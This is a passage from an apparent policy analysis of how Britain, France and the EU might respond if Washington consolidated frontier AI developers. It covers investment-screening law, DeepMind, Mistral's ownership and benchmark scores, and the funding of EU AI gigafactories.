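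State ownership or a merged public-private company would probably trigger the Act. The new owner would indirectly acquire DeepMind's British company, and AI is one of 17 sensitive sectors in which a buyer must get approval before its stake passes 25 percent. Without approval, the acquisition is void under British law. The 5 percent stake that Sam Altman suggested is well below that threshold.

The Act also covers valuable information, including computer code, even when it is outside Britain, if someone uses it to serve British customers. In principle, a minister could therefore review the transfer of Gemini's weights to the program even if the weights had never left California. However, a British order could hardly make the US government return them. Ministers could fine Google, which earns a lot in Britain, but Google would still have to obey the US government, which could retaliate with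 tariffs.

A pending takeover shows how the Act normally works. In July 2026 Arlington Capital, an American private equity firm, offered £345.6 million for Gooch & Housego, a British company that makes optical parts for weapons and aircraft. The Digital Sovereignty Brief's *DSIT is abolished* (2026) reports that the offer depended on clearance under the Act. Because Arlington needed Britain's approval, ministers could ask for promises about jobs, sites and technology. If the US government already controlled Alphabet, it would need much less from British ministers.

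Ministers could still bargain over the British side of the business. They might get Google to keep the laboratory open, preserve the AI Security Institute's access, or release researchers from contracts that stopped them from working elsewhere. They would have no say over whether individual researchers moved, though, because their power to review acquisitions does not cover hiring.

Britain also has its own power to require a license for sending technology abroad, and ministers could extend these export controls to AI code that Google's staff write in London. This would be the June order in reverse. It might stop the program from taking new British work, but it would not affect weights already in California and would make it hard for London staff to do their jobs. A British government would probably threaten such controls, if at all, only to get a better deal.

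### Buying the laboratory back

In a 2018 essay, the investor Ian Hogarth, who later led the British government's AI taskforce, asked whether Britain should have blocked DeepMind's sale to Google and whether it could still buy the company back and make it independent. Davies quotes these questions and calls the essay prescient.

ThePrint's column supposes that DeepMind accounts for 1 percent of Alphabet's value. Alphabet was worth roughly $4.4 trillion in August 2026, so that share would be worth about $44 billion, or £33 billion, more than 80 times what Google paid for DeepMind. The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, and Google would surely want a higher price for the laboratory that builds its main AI product.

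For that money Britain might get offices, employment contracts and some patents. The employees could resign the next day. Unless the sale included Gemini's weights, those who stayed would have to train a new model from scratch, which they could not do if the sale also left out chips. If Washington had already taken control of Gemini, Google could not sell the weights to Britain without American permission. DeepMind sold itself in 2014 partly because it needed computing power, and as an independent company it would now need far more.

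A golden share would be cheaper. It gives a government a veto over certain decisions, such as selling a company or moving its headquarters. Britain has golden shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, and the US government took one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of approving its sale to a Japanese company. A British golden share in DeepMind could stop Alphabet from closing the London headquarters or selling the British company. It could not make Google keep important work there, and Alphabet would have to agree to the share unless Parliament imposed it by law.

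Britain would get more from a copy of the weights on British soil, with enough chips to run it and a legal right to keep using it if access ended. Hospitals and government departments could then keep using the last model they received, perhaps for years, though it would soon be out of date for cyber defense. Britain would have to negotiate this before any merger, while Google still wanted British contracts and goodwill. Even then, Washington might refuse to let the weights leave the United States. Ministers should be wary of looser promises. The pledges that foreign buyers make to governments usually expire or leave the buyer a way out, according to ThePrint's column, which cites SoftBank's promise to add jobs in Cambridge when it bought the chip designer Arm.

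### Could the people who left found a rival?

Some DeepMind researchers have already started companies, even without a cutoff to push them. David Silver, a well-known researcher there, left in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion before it had a product. Shehadi reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised the investment, which was meant to create a British challenger worth $5.1 billion. The $1.1 billion is a huge sum by British standards, but Google plans to spend up to $205 billion on data centers and other equipment in 2026. At that rate, it would spend $1.1 billion in about two days.

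Other departures have helped American companies. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic with two colleagues from London. Google's former chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to start a company with Alphabet as a founding investor. Researchers who want to stay at the frontier have mostly gone where the best models and most chips already are.

A merger would change those incentives. Anthropic and OpenAI would also be in the program, so a researcher whom the program locked out could not join a nearby competitor in King's Cross. Some Google staff would presumably refuse to work for a program that the US government ran. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter against the deal, according to Nolan, and a group of London staff launched a bid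 for union recognition the next month.

A British company might therefore be able to recruit an unusually strong team. Its founders would know how to train a frontier model and which approaches had failed, but they could not legally take Google's code or weights. They might also have to wait, because British courts enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, which California bans. DeepMind has reportedly used these clauses to keep some researchers from joining rivals for up to a year, which is a long time in AI. Parliament could cancel such clauses at almost no cost to the Treasury, and this would probably help a British rival more than anything in the investment act.

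The founders would still need tens of billions of pounds and a supply of American-designed chips. Without both, they could build good specialist models and do interesting research but would struggle to replace Gemini.

### What Britain has paid for

British governments have so far put public money into start-ups, computing and chips, but far too little to keep a developer at the frontier.

Britain's main fund for companies is the £500 million Sovereign AI fund. More than a third of the companies it has backed are American-owned, according to government disclosures that Darling obtained under freedom of information law (*Who owns the future?*, 2026). These companies can still employ British researchers and pay British taxes. But if the fund is meant to give Britain something Washington can't switch off, American ownership is a serious weakness, as DeepMind's case suggests.

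More of the companies may end up with American owners later. The Digital Sovereignty Brief cites figures from Tech Nation, which promotes British start-ups. According to those figures, American buyers accounted for 57 pence of every pound from sales and flotations of British AI companies, and British buyers for 9 pence. Tech Nation's partner calculated this using its own method, so the exact split is doubtful. But Tech Nation had little reason to exaggerate the problem, since its job is to advertise Britain to investors.

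In June 2026, days before the Anthropic order, Keir Starmer's government announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. Koopman (2026), in *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race*, reported that it included £750 million for a national supercomputer due to be running by 2030. Ministers set aside £400 million for advanced chips, including £150 million for chips that run finished models. Kendall, then technology secretary, called hardware "a race Britain can win". Britain has good chip designers, but companies abroad would still have to manufacture their most advanced products.

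The supercomputer would be useful in a cutoff if Britain had a model to run on it. By 2030, however, it might be small compared with the leading developers' machines, and university scientists will also want to use it.

British technology companies want much more. *Resilience or reliance* (Koopman, 2026) reports that in September executives from BT, Leonardo and other firms signed an open letter asking for over £20 billion across five years for computing power, data centers, energy and government purchases of AI. Cosine, a British AI laboratory, organized the letter. Many of the signatories would benefit from the spending, so the figure partly reflects their commercial interests.

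Spending £4 billion a year would take a larger share of national income than Britain's first atomic bomb did, yet it would be less than 3 percent of what Google plans to invest in 2026. Google's total pays for search and cloud services as well as AI, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters.

### Burnham and the American deal

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, after Starmer resigned. On July 21 he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had signed the memorandum with Google. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which is close to the prime minister and also houses a new AI taskforce. The unit that screens foreign investment went to a new business department. If the US government took over Gemini, the officials who understood the models would work in a different department from those who could review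 the deal, an arrangement that would be manageable but not ideal in a crisis.

Burnham also inherited a technology agreement with the United States that had barely started. Trump and Starmer announced the Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025, alongside £31 billion of investment pledges from American technology companies. It stalled almost at once over food standards, online safety rules and Britain's digital services tax, a 2 percent levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Kirkwood (2026) writes in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that talks restarted in February but had not settled the tax or the safety rules by late October. Some of the investment pledges had collapsed by then. OpenAI had shelved a British data center in April, citing energy prices and uncertainty about copyright law.

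The dispute matters because Washington would probably make the same demands when negotiating access to a consolidated program. It has threatened 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. Burnham's government has said it is willing to discuss Britain's tax and might replace it if there were a global agreement. If Burnham is willing to discuss the tax to avoid tariffs, he would presumably discuss a wide range of concessions to keep Gemini running in hospitals.

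### The Manchester Compact

Burnham's main AI proposal is about safety. On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

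The AI Security Institute had written to Burnham the day before. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's leaders as saying there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend, and reports that they saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. Burnham told the committee that AI capable of improving itself had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (CNA, 2026). He wants international agreement before Britain passes its own AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), although some members of Parliament want stronger rules at home sooner.

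If Washington merged its developers, the compact would be more valuable but harder to get. At present, independent checks would apply to several companies, and the US government could help enforce them. In a consolidated program, the US government would have to agree to report its own accidents and let outsiders inspect its own project. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, already lists American reservations among the obstacles, along with China's ambitions and pressure from technology companies.

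Britain's best argument for a role in those checks is the AI Security Institute, which has experienced testers and already gets early access to American companies' models. An American program might welcome the institute's help, much as American officials wanted British nuclear work again after Sputnik worried them in the late 1950s. But the program could withdraw access at any time, since the institute's arrangements with companies are mostly voluntary.

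Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). That role would be hard to combine with a crash program to catch up with the Americans. A government that warned the world about losing control of AI would face questions if it then paid a laboratory to build more powerful systems as fast as possible, even if it promised to follow its own rules. The compact therefore gives Britain a modest additional reason to seek a place in an American program rather than found a competitor.

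### Junior partner or rival

There is a strong case that Britain would settle for being a junior partner. It reportedly first responded to the Anthropic order by asking for an exemption. It bought Polaris despite fears of dependence, and it dropped its plan for a navigation system because GPS was good enough. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Google DeepMind, argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that Europe will have to follow the American lead. Washington would also have a reason to make a deal, since London's researchers and testers could help the program.

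People who expect Britain to build its own frontier AI can point to its 1947 decision to make an atomic bomb when it was nearly bankrupt. London has the researchers, and a merger might release many of them at once. British politics has also moved in that direction. Even before the Anthropic order, Kendall had defined AI sovereignty as reducing excessive dependence and gaining more leverage. Burnham reportedly wants to rely less on American technology, and public concern about foreign ownership of infrastructure is growing, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026).

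But few of the people calling for British AI want Britain to copy Gemini. The Chatham House article advises against trying to build more computing power than the United States or China. It recommends enough domestic capacity to run essential services, with any surplus going to British start-ups, universities and technology shared with other middle powers. George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, told the Guardian that the country should not depend solely on systems that others could switch off. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that he has smaller, nationally owned models in mind and does not want to copy the frontier laboratories. Britain could build this kind of backup capacity while accepting a junior role in an American program.

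Partnership with a domestic reserve seems the most likely outcome, and its quality would depend on how early Britain asked. Today Britain can offer Google contracts, skilled staff and a respected testing body in return for a copy of the weights or a binding promise of access. If Gemini's remaining leaders follow Kavukcuoglu to California, Britain will have less to offer each year.

Washington could still push Britain toward building frontier AI by locking out London's researchers, refusing licenses and offering the British government no assured access. Ministers would then face thousands of angry voters in the technology industry and have a large pool of unemployed specialists, but they would lack the money and chips to compete alone. They would probably look for other governments in the same position, such as France, which already has a company that loosely qualifies as a frontier developer.

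## France and Mistral

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, builds large language models and publishes the weights of many of them. It has no American parent, so France could stop a US program from acquiring it, which Britain probably could not do with Google DeepMind. That makes Mistral the best available test of whether an ally would give up a laboratory it controls. The test is imperfect because Mistral's models are well behind the frontier, and Washington might not want the company enough to make a serious offer.

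### Owners and money

American venture capital firms led Mistral's first three funding rounds, and manufacturers led the next two. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of Mistral. A year later Samsung led a round that raised €3 billion and valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. That was slightly above the €20 billion discussed over the summer, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. One co-leader was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that large technology companies would not have to raise money abroad.

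Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists 20 other investors in the round. Many are American, including Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed, Nvidia, Salesforce and funds that BlackRock manages. The French state has a minority stake through its investment bank, Bpifrance, and Luxembourg bought shares too. In September 2025 Mistral said its founders together held majority control, according to an AFP story in the Columbia Gorge News. Investors received about another seventh of the company in the Samsung round, so the founders' share has presumably shrunk, though they may well still control the votes. If they do, the American shareholders could not force a sale.

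Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said early in 2026 that he expected revenue to pass €1 billion that year. That would be less than 2 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put at more than $65 billion in August. Mistral has announced partnerships with many large European companies, but ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* found few concrete contracts behind them.

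Mistral is spending heavily on computing. According to NeuronFeed, it is equipping a site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, with 13,800 Nvidia chips. (The weapons division of France's Atomic Energy Commission has a center in the same town. The US government once refused the division an American supercomputer.) Mistral is also working with Bpifrance, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX on a much larger 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris, which they aim to open in 2028.

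### How far behind the frontier

Mistral released its largest model, the trillion-parameter Large 4, as a preview on October 6, 2026, and published the weights at the end of the month. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single score, the Intelligence Index. In mid-November, Large 4 scored 26 on version 5 of the index, and the leading American model scored 65.

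| Model | Developer | Score | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, US | 65 | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, US | 62 | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 46 | Not by late October |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek and Z.ai, China | About 32 | Yes |
| Large 4 | Mistral, France | 26 | Yes |

The source for the top score is Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, five points above its predecessor. The Chinese scores date from October 27, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched this version of the index. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, gives the score for Large 4 and adds that Mistral's model card places it behind the leading Chinese open models.

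The size of the gap depends a lot on the tests. Large 4 scored 38 on the previous version of the index. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that this made it the best model from outside the United States and China, though open models from four Chinese developers beat it. In version 5, 60 percent of the score comes from private tests or tests with withheld answers. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points when the index changed, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). Developers may have trained the open models on questions that were already online, deliberately or not. The new tests may also favor the American models' strengths. A government that had judged its reserve by the older scores would have thought the reserve was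 much closer to the frontier than the new scores suggest.

Large 4 does better at coding. Mistral reports that it effectively ties GLM-5.3 on another Artificial Analysis index, for coding agents, and uses 47 percent fewer tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) per task. In blind comparisons, graders preferred its code to that of three leading Chinese open models. But they preferred Claude Opus 5.5, which is no longer Anthropic's best model, over Large 4 in 78 percent of comparisons.

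### What France could do with it in a cutoff

If Washington cut France off from every American model tomorrow, French ministries could move much of their work to Large 4. Cloutier and colleagues think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic its fortune. If so, Large 4 presumably can too, since it codes about as well. Drafting letters and searching medical records are probably easier. Users would notice more mistakes and have to check more of the work, but most public services could keep running.

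Cyber defense would be a bigger problem. Large 4 scored 82 percent, the highest of any model, on an Artificial Analysis security test that requires a model to reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then fix it. Maier points out that several leading American models scored close to zero because they refused to attempt the task, so the result is weak evidence of which model is most skilled. A French security agency might still like a model that does not refuse. But on the wider set of security tests, Large 4 scored 51 percent, behind DeepSeek's 57. An attacker with the American program's best model would probably find flaws that the agency had missed.

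Large 4 also needs expensive hardware. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up roughly a terabyte of memory. That is most of the memory in a server with eight top Nvidia chips. A ministry could buy several of these servers, but a small hospital would probably have to rent the model from a company that ran it for many customers.

Mistral has room to improve. It trained Large 4 over about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centers, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*. Even at $5 per chip-hour, such a run would cost only around $30 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. The Bruyères-le-Châtel cluster could give the next model more than three times as many chips. That might well be enough to catch today's open Chinese models, but the American developers have far more chips and will have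 better models by then.

### What French law could stop

A foreign investor needs the economy minister's approval before taking control of a French company in a sensitive activity. Investors from outside Europe face a lower threshold of 25 percent of the voting rights, or 10 percent if the company is listed on a stock exchange. AI has been on France's list of critical technologies since 2019, but the rules apply only to AI research that serves a sensitive purpose, such as defense or essential infrastructure. They might not cover a start-up that made shopping assistants, but they do cover Mistral because it works for the French military.

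The minister can approve a deal, attach conditions or refuse. A deal made without approval is void, and the fine can reach twice the value of the investment. Ministers have used these powers against American buyers. In 2020 they stopped Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes parts for night-vision equipment. In 2023 they blocked Flowserve's purchase of Velan, a Canadian valve maker, because Velan's French subsidiaries supplied the country's nuclear submarines. The minister would probably also block a US program from taking control of Mistral by buying a foreign company that held a controlling stake in it.

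If Washington directed private companies through licenses and orders, it would have no direct legal authority over Mistral, which is not an American company. It could pressure Mistral's American shareholders, but they hold only a minority stake.

However, vetoing a foreign investment leaves the company without the buyer's money. In 1964 the French government resisted General Electric's investment in the computer maker Machines Bull, then gave way because Bull was running out of cash and no French rescuer would pay enough. In 2013 a French minister stopped Yahoo from buying most of the video site Dailymotion, which stayed French and never caught up with YouTube. French law could therefore keep Mistral out of American ownership for as long as someone else was willing to fund it.

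### The state as customer and champion

The French state is also an important customer. At the end of 2025 the armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement that lets the military and related research bodies use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. In May 2026 Caisse des Dépôts (2026), a public financial institution, announced an agreement with Mistral for AI services and computing power that involved 19 of its subsidiaries. The state-owned power company EDF also has a deal with Mistral. Mistral's partnership with Airbus includes defense and space.

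These customers would be a serious obstacle to a sale. Szczepanski (2026), in *Mistral AI*, argues that the company has turned its technical weakness into a selling point by concentrating on local installation and control of data. That pitch has become even easier since the June cutoff, and Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, describes Mistral courting businesses that fear losing access to closed American models. These customers would have little reason to buy from Mistral if the US government owned it, because its models are not the best and they choose it mainly for its independence. So even a buyer with no interest in French politics should expect to lose much of the company's revenue after the purchase.

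President Emmanuel Macron has urged large companies to buy from Mistral and made it a central part of a €109 billion national AI plan, according to The Daily Upside. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes the company as Macron's standard-bearer for French innovation. Macron cannot run in the 2027 presidential election, but his successor would probably take a similar position. Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella both called for European-controlled AI after the June order, so either would find it hard to approve a sale of Mistral to Washington a year or two later. Mensch said in January 2025 that Mistral was not for sale.

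All of this is easy to say while nobody is offering to buy Mistral. French governments also rely on American software when they think they need it. The domestic intelligence service started using data-analysis software from the American company Palantir after the 2015 terrorist attacks, and renewed the contract in December 2025 despite years of complaints that France should have its own.

### How Washington could weaken Mistral without buying it

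Nvidia supplies the chips Mistral trains on, owns some of Mistral's shares, and is a partner in the planned campus near Paris. It must also obey American export rules. If Washington required a license for new chips and then refused it, the chips already in France would keep working, so Mistral could go on serving Large 4 and train a successor or two. The refusal would do much more harm to the larger campus, because at 1.4 gigawatts it would need several hundred thousand chips, and nobody in Europe makes a good substitute.

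This threat is more useful to Washington than an offer to buy the company. American officials would not need French approval, and they could restore supplies in return for French concessions. They have also treated European countries differently before. A short-lived rule from January 2025 would have let France buy American chips freely while limiting sales to Poland. France would have some means of responding, because ASML's machines are essential for making Nvidia's chips. But the Dutch government controls the licenses for those machines, and it might not risk its own relations with Washington for a French company.

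Mistral's American shareholders are a smaller problem. If Washington told them to stop funding Mistral, the company would lose some of its easiest sources of capital, but ASML, Samsung and public European investors might be able to fill part of the gap. But ASML and Samsung, the lead investors, have reasons to avoid a quarrel with Washington, because ASML relies on American parts and customers and Samsung has chip factories in Texas.

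The program could also hire Mistral's researchers, and French investment screening would not apply. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million each. Mistral's €3 billion round would pay for about thirty such offers. In a policy paper on keeping talent in Europe, Mistral complains about "misaligned equity frameworks", meaning European rules that make it harder to pay staff in shares.

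But a merger could also send people to Mistral. Mensch came from Google DeepMind, and his two cofounders came from Meta's Paris laboratory. American developers still employ many researchers in Paris, and Mistral would be the obvious choice for those excluded from the program. It could offer them a sizable cluster and customers from the first day, which a new British company could not.

### What publishing the weights changes

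Anyone who has downloaded Mistral's Large 4 has the complete model, and no later owner of the company can take it back. The US program could already download it for free. Buying Mistral would give the program the company's staff, data centers and any unreleased models, but not a monopoly over Large 4. The main reason to buy the company would be to stop it from publishing its next model.

The license leaves a weak point. Users may run and modify Large 4 commercially, but a company that offers it to others as a service needs a separate license from Mistral, as Maier explains. A new owner could refuse to grant new licenses and perhaps to renew old ones. A ministry with its own servers could keep using Large 4, but a hospital that rented it from a hosting company might lose it. France could pass a law that let the hosting companies continue, and it would be sensible to write that right into public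 contracts now, while Mistral has good reason to agree.

Absorbing Mistral would hurt France slowly, because downloaded copies of Mistral's models would go out of date only gradually. Cutting off British users' access to Gemini, by contrast, could disrupt them within an afternoon.

France would not be helpless without Mistral, because it could use other published models, several of which are better than Large 4. A ministry that ran GLM-5.3 on its own servers would not send data to China. It might still worry about hidden flaws in the weights, or about relying on Chinese companies to keep publishing. Moonshot's best model was still unpublished in late October. Both concerns are decent reasons to keep Mistral going.

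Open weights would make Mistral a greater concern for an American program as Mistral's models improved. Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. At present this adds little to the danger, because stronger Chinese models are also free to download. If Mistral came close to the frontier and kept publishing its weights, it would give every other developer much of what the program was trying to keep secret. People who want a merger to slow AI development would then have to persuade France as well as China.

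### Which offer Paris would take

The French government would almost certainly block the sale of Mistral to a US program. The law lets ministers refuse, nearly all the leading politicians are committed to European control, and a US takeover would ruin much of Mistral's business. The government would probably also refuse an arrangement in which Mistral stayed French on paper but did its research under American direction. De Gaulle rejected the US offer of Polaris missiles for similar reasons.

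France has been much more willing to buy American products than to accept American control. It bought supercomputers for its civilian nuclear researchers as soon as it could, and it kept using Palantir. So it would probably accept a deal that guaranteed access to the program's models and a supply of chips, provided Mistral stayed independent. French hospitals and banks would want the better models, and ministers could say they had given up nothing.

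Washington would want something in return, most likely a limit on what Mistral publishes. Mistral let developers, security experts and government authorities test Large 4 for about three weeks before releasing the weights. Paris might agree to longer tests, and to holding back models that proved unusually good at hacking or designing weapons. This would be a reasonable safety measure, but it would leave France somewhat less protected, since a later owner could withdraw a model that Mistral never published. France should ask to keep copies of any such model for its own use.

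The refusal to sell would be hardest to sustain if Mistral ran short of money. The €3 billion it raised in September is about 2 percent of what Google plans to invest in 2026. If Mistral's next few models fell further behind and private investors lost interest, ministers would face the choice their predecessors faced over Machines Bull, with a willing American buyer and no French one. France already has large budget deficits and could hardly fund a frontier developer alone. Most of the money would have to come from other European governments, which would want a say in what Mistral built and where.

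## The European Union's attempt to fund its own frontier capacity

The European Union is the obvious place for Mistral to look for more public money, because the combined economic output of its 27 members is about six times that of France. So far the EU has funded a network of fairly small computing centers, opened bidding for seven much larger ones, and helped launch a joint research laboratory with a modest budget. Most of the larger sums mentioned in European speeches are proposals or estimates of what Europe needs that no government has agreed to fund.

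### Decided, proposed and paid

The seven larger centers, which the EU calls AI gigafactories, are its biggest project. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened the bidding on July 30, 2026. Four sites would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three would have at least 100,000 each, according to *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), a note from the digital policy think tank Open Future. The total would be at least 600,000 chips for about €30 billion, or roughly €50,000 per chip, including buildings and power supply. Governments would provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). But the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, and it has not yet chosen any bidders or paid any gigafactory.

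The EU has put money into 19 smaller centers, called AI factories, which give start-ups and small companies free support. EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, puts the total investment at €2.6 billion across 16 countries.

Europe's nearest equivalent to a joint frontier developer is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which will be a non-profit laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission launched it on December 2, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, and governments will add time on public computers, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*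 puts the initial funding at over €1 billion, probably because it includes the computing time, and reports that the laboratory should start work on frontier models in the second quarter of 2027.

Two other Commission proposals need approval from the European Parliament and the member governments. One is a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which would invest in European technology companies. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, objects that the fund relies on private money that Brussels cannot command. The other is a Cloud and AI Development Act to speed up data center construction. When the Commission announced its plans for the law in 2025, it aimed to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years.

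The most ambitious figures have the least commitment behind them. On November 30 the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, recommended raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030. The Commission promised to review his recommendations, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), but The News International's *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (2026) notes that they are not binding. Earlier that month Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin that Europe needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, a goal much wider than AI models, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). The public share of gigafactory funding would cover 2 percent of that estimate.

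| Plan | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI factories | €2.6 billion | Under way |
| AI gigafactories | €30 billion | Bidding open, about €1 billion of EU money committed, none paid |
| EFAI laboratory | Over €1 billion | Launched, not yet operating |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | €50 billion | Commission proposal |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | No fixed sum | Commission proposal |
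| 15 percent of world computing | No budget | Envoy's recommendation |
| Technological sovereignty | At least €500 billion | Estimate of need |

### How the gigafactories would get their money

A regulation from early 2026 allowed the EU to support the gigafactories either by helping to pay for the computers or by promising to buy computing time once they were running. The Commission chose the second option, under which private investors have to build the entire gigafactory first. The EU will buy time worth up to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match that amount, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

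El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that the EU's contribution is also limited to €500 million at some sites and €1 billion at others. If the lower limit applies to the four medium sites and the higher one to the three large sites, the EU could pay at most €5 billion, which equals the €1 billion it has committed plus the €4 billion it hopes to take from its next long-term budget. Matching contributions from the states would bring the total to €10 billion. The headline figure therefore depends on every site getting the maximum, the states matching all of it, and 27 governments agreeing on a budget they are still negotiating.

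Paying later protects taxpayers, since the EU will owe nothing for chips that never arrive. But investors will need other customers for most of the capacity, and Europe may not have enough of them. The tender therefore allows large American cloud companies to sign up as major early customers, so Microsoft and Google could end up renting much of a center that Europe built to escape dependence on them. The services these American companies run "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty" that apply to the rest of the site, according to Open Future's quotation from the tender.

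The chips would be on European soil, so a European government could pass a law to take over the capacity if Washington cut off American models. Getting more chips would be much harder. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the winning bidders obtain hardware, but all three are American, and a letter of intent would not override an American export order.

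Gupta argues that the EU usually meets its technology targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and misses them when it depends on private money. The gigafactory plan combines the two approaches. Private investors are supposed to pay two-thirds of the cost, as they were for Galileo until that plan collapsed.

### Why 27 governments are slow

The Commission can propose laws and budgets, but the European Parliament and ministers from the member states have to approve EU laws, and every government must also agree to the long-term budget. The current budget ends in 2027. Any of the 27 governments could hold up the next one over farm subsidies or migration, which would also delay the other €4 billion for the gigafactories.

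Each participating government also has to raise its own matching share. When the bidding opened, 18 of the 27 member states had signed an agreement to buy computing time together, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Several governments had hoped to use the EU's pandemic recovery fund. In March, KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, warned that the fund's rules required governments to sign contracts by June and pay out the money by August. The Commission did not open the bidding until the end of July.

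The timetable has slipped three times since then. Bids were originally due on November 12. In October, having received no bids, the Commission extended the deadline to December 3, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids may not mean much, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment. EuroHPC then set separate deadlines for the two groups of sites. It moved one to February 4, 2027, so that governments could finish their national budget procedures, as it explained in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). At the end of November, it moved the other to December 30 to help the bidders.

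The Commission still plans to choose the winners early in 2027. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) allows 18 months from selection to the start of operations, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives the target as mid-2028. For bids that arrive in February, autumn 2028 looks more realistic. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI, which did not have to go through 18 finance ministries as the EU effort does, installed 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in about four months.

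Dividing the money among countries also affects what Europe builds. EuroHPC expects the gigafactories to be in at least seven countries, which makes it easier to win votes for the budget. A frontier developer would rather have its chips in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections. Splitting 600,000 chips among seven groups of owners, each with its own customers, would make it difficult to use them all to train one model. France and West Germany had similar trouble dividing the work on Symphonie.

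EFAI is partly a way to avoid these problems, because seven governments could start it without waiting for the other twenty. The seven will still have to agree on who directs the research and where to put the computers. If the work became secret, the Commission's role would probably shrink, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

### What the frontier costs

OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its costs were therefore close to $21 billion, or about €18 billion at the exchange rate McNeil (2026) used in July in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*.

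| European money | Amount | Time OpenAI takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| All seven gigafactories | €30 billion | Five months |
| The public share of the gigafactories | €10 billion | Seven weeks |
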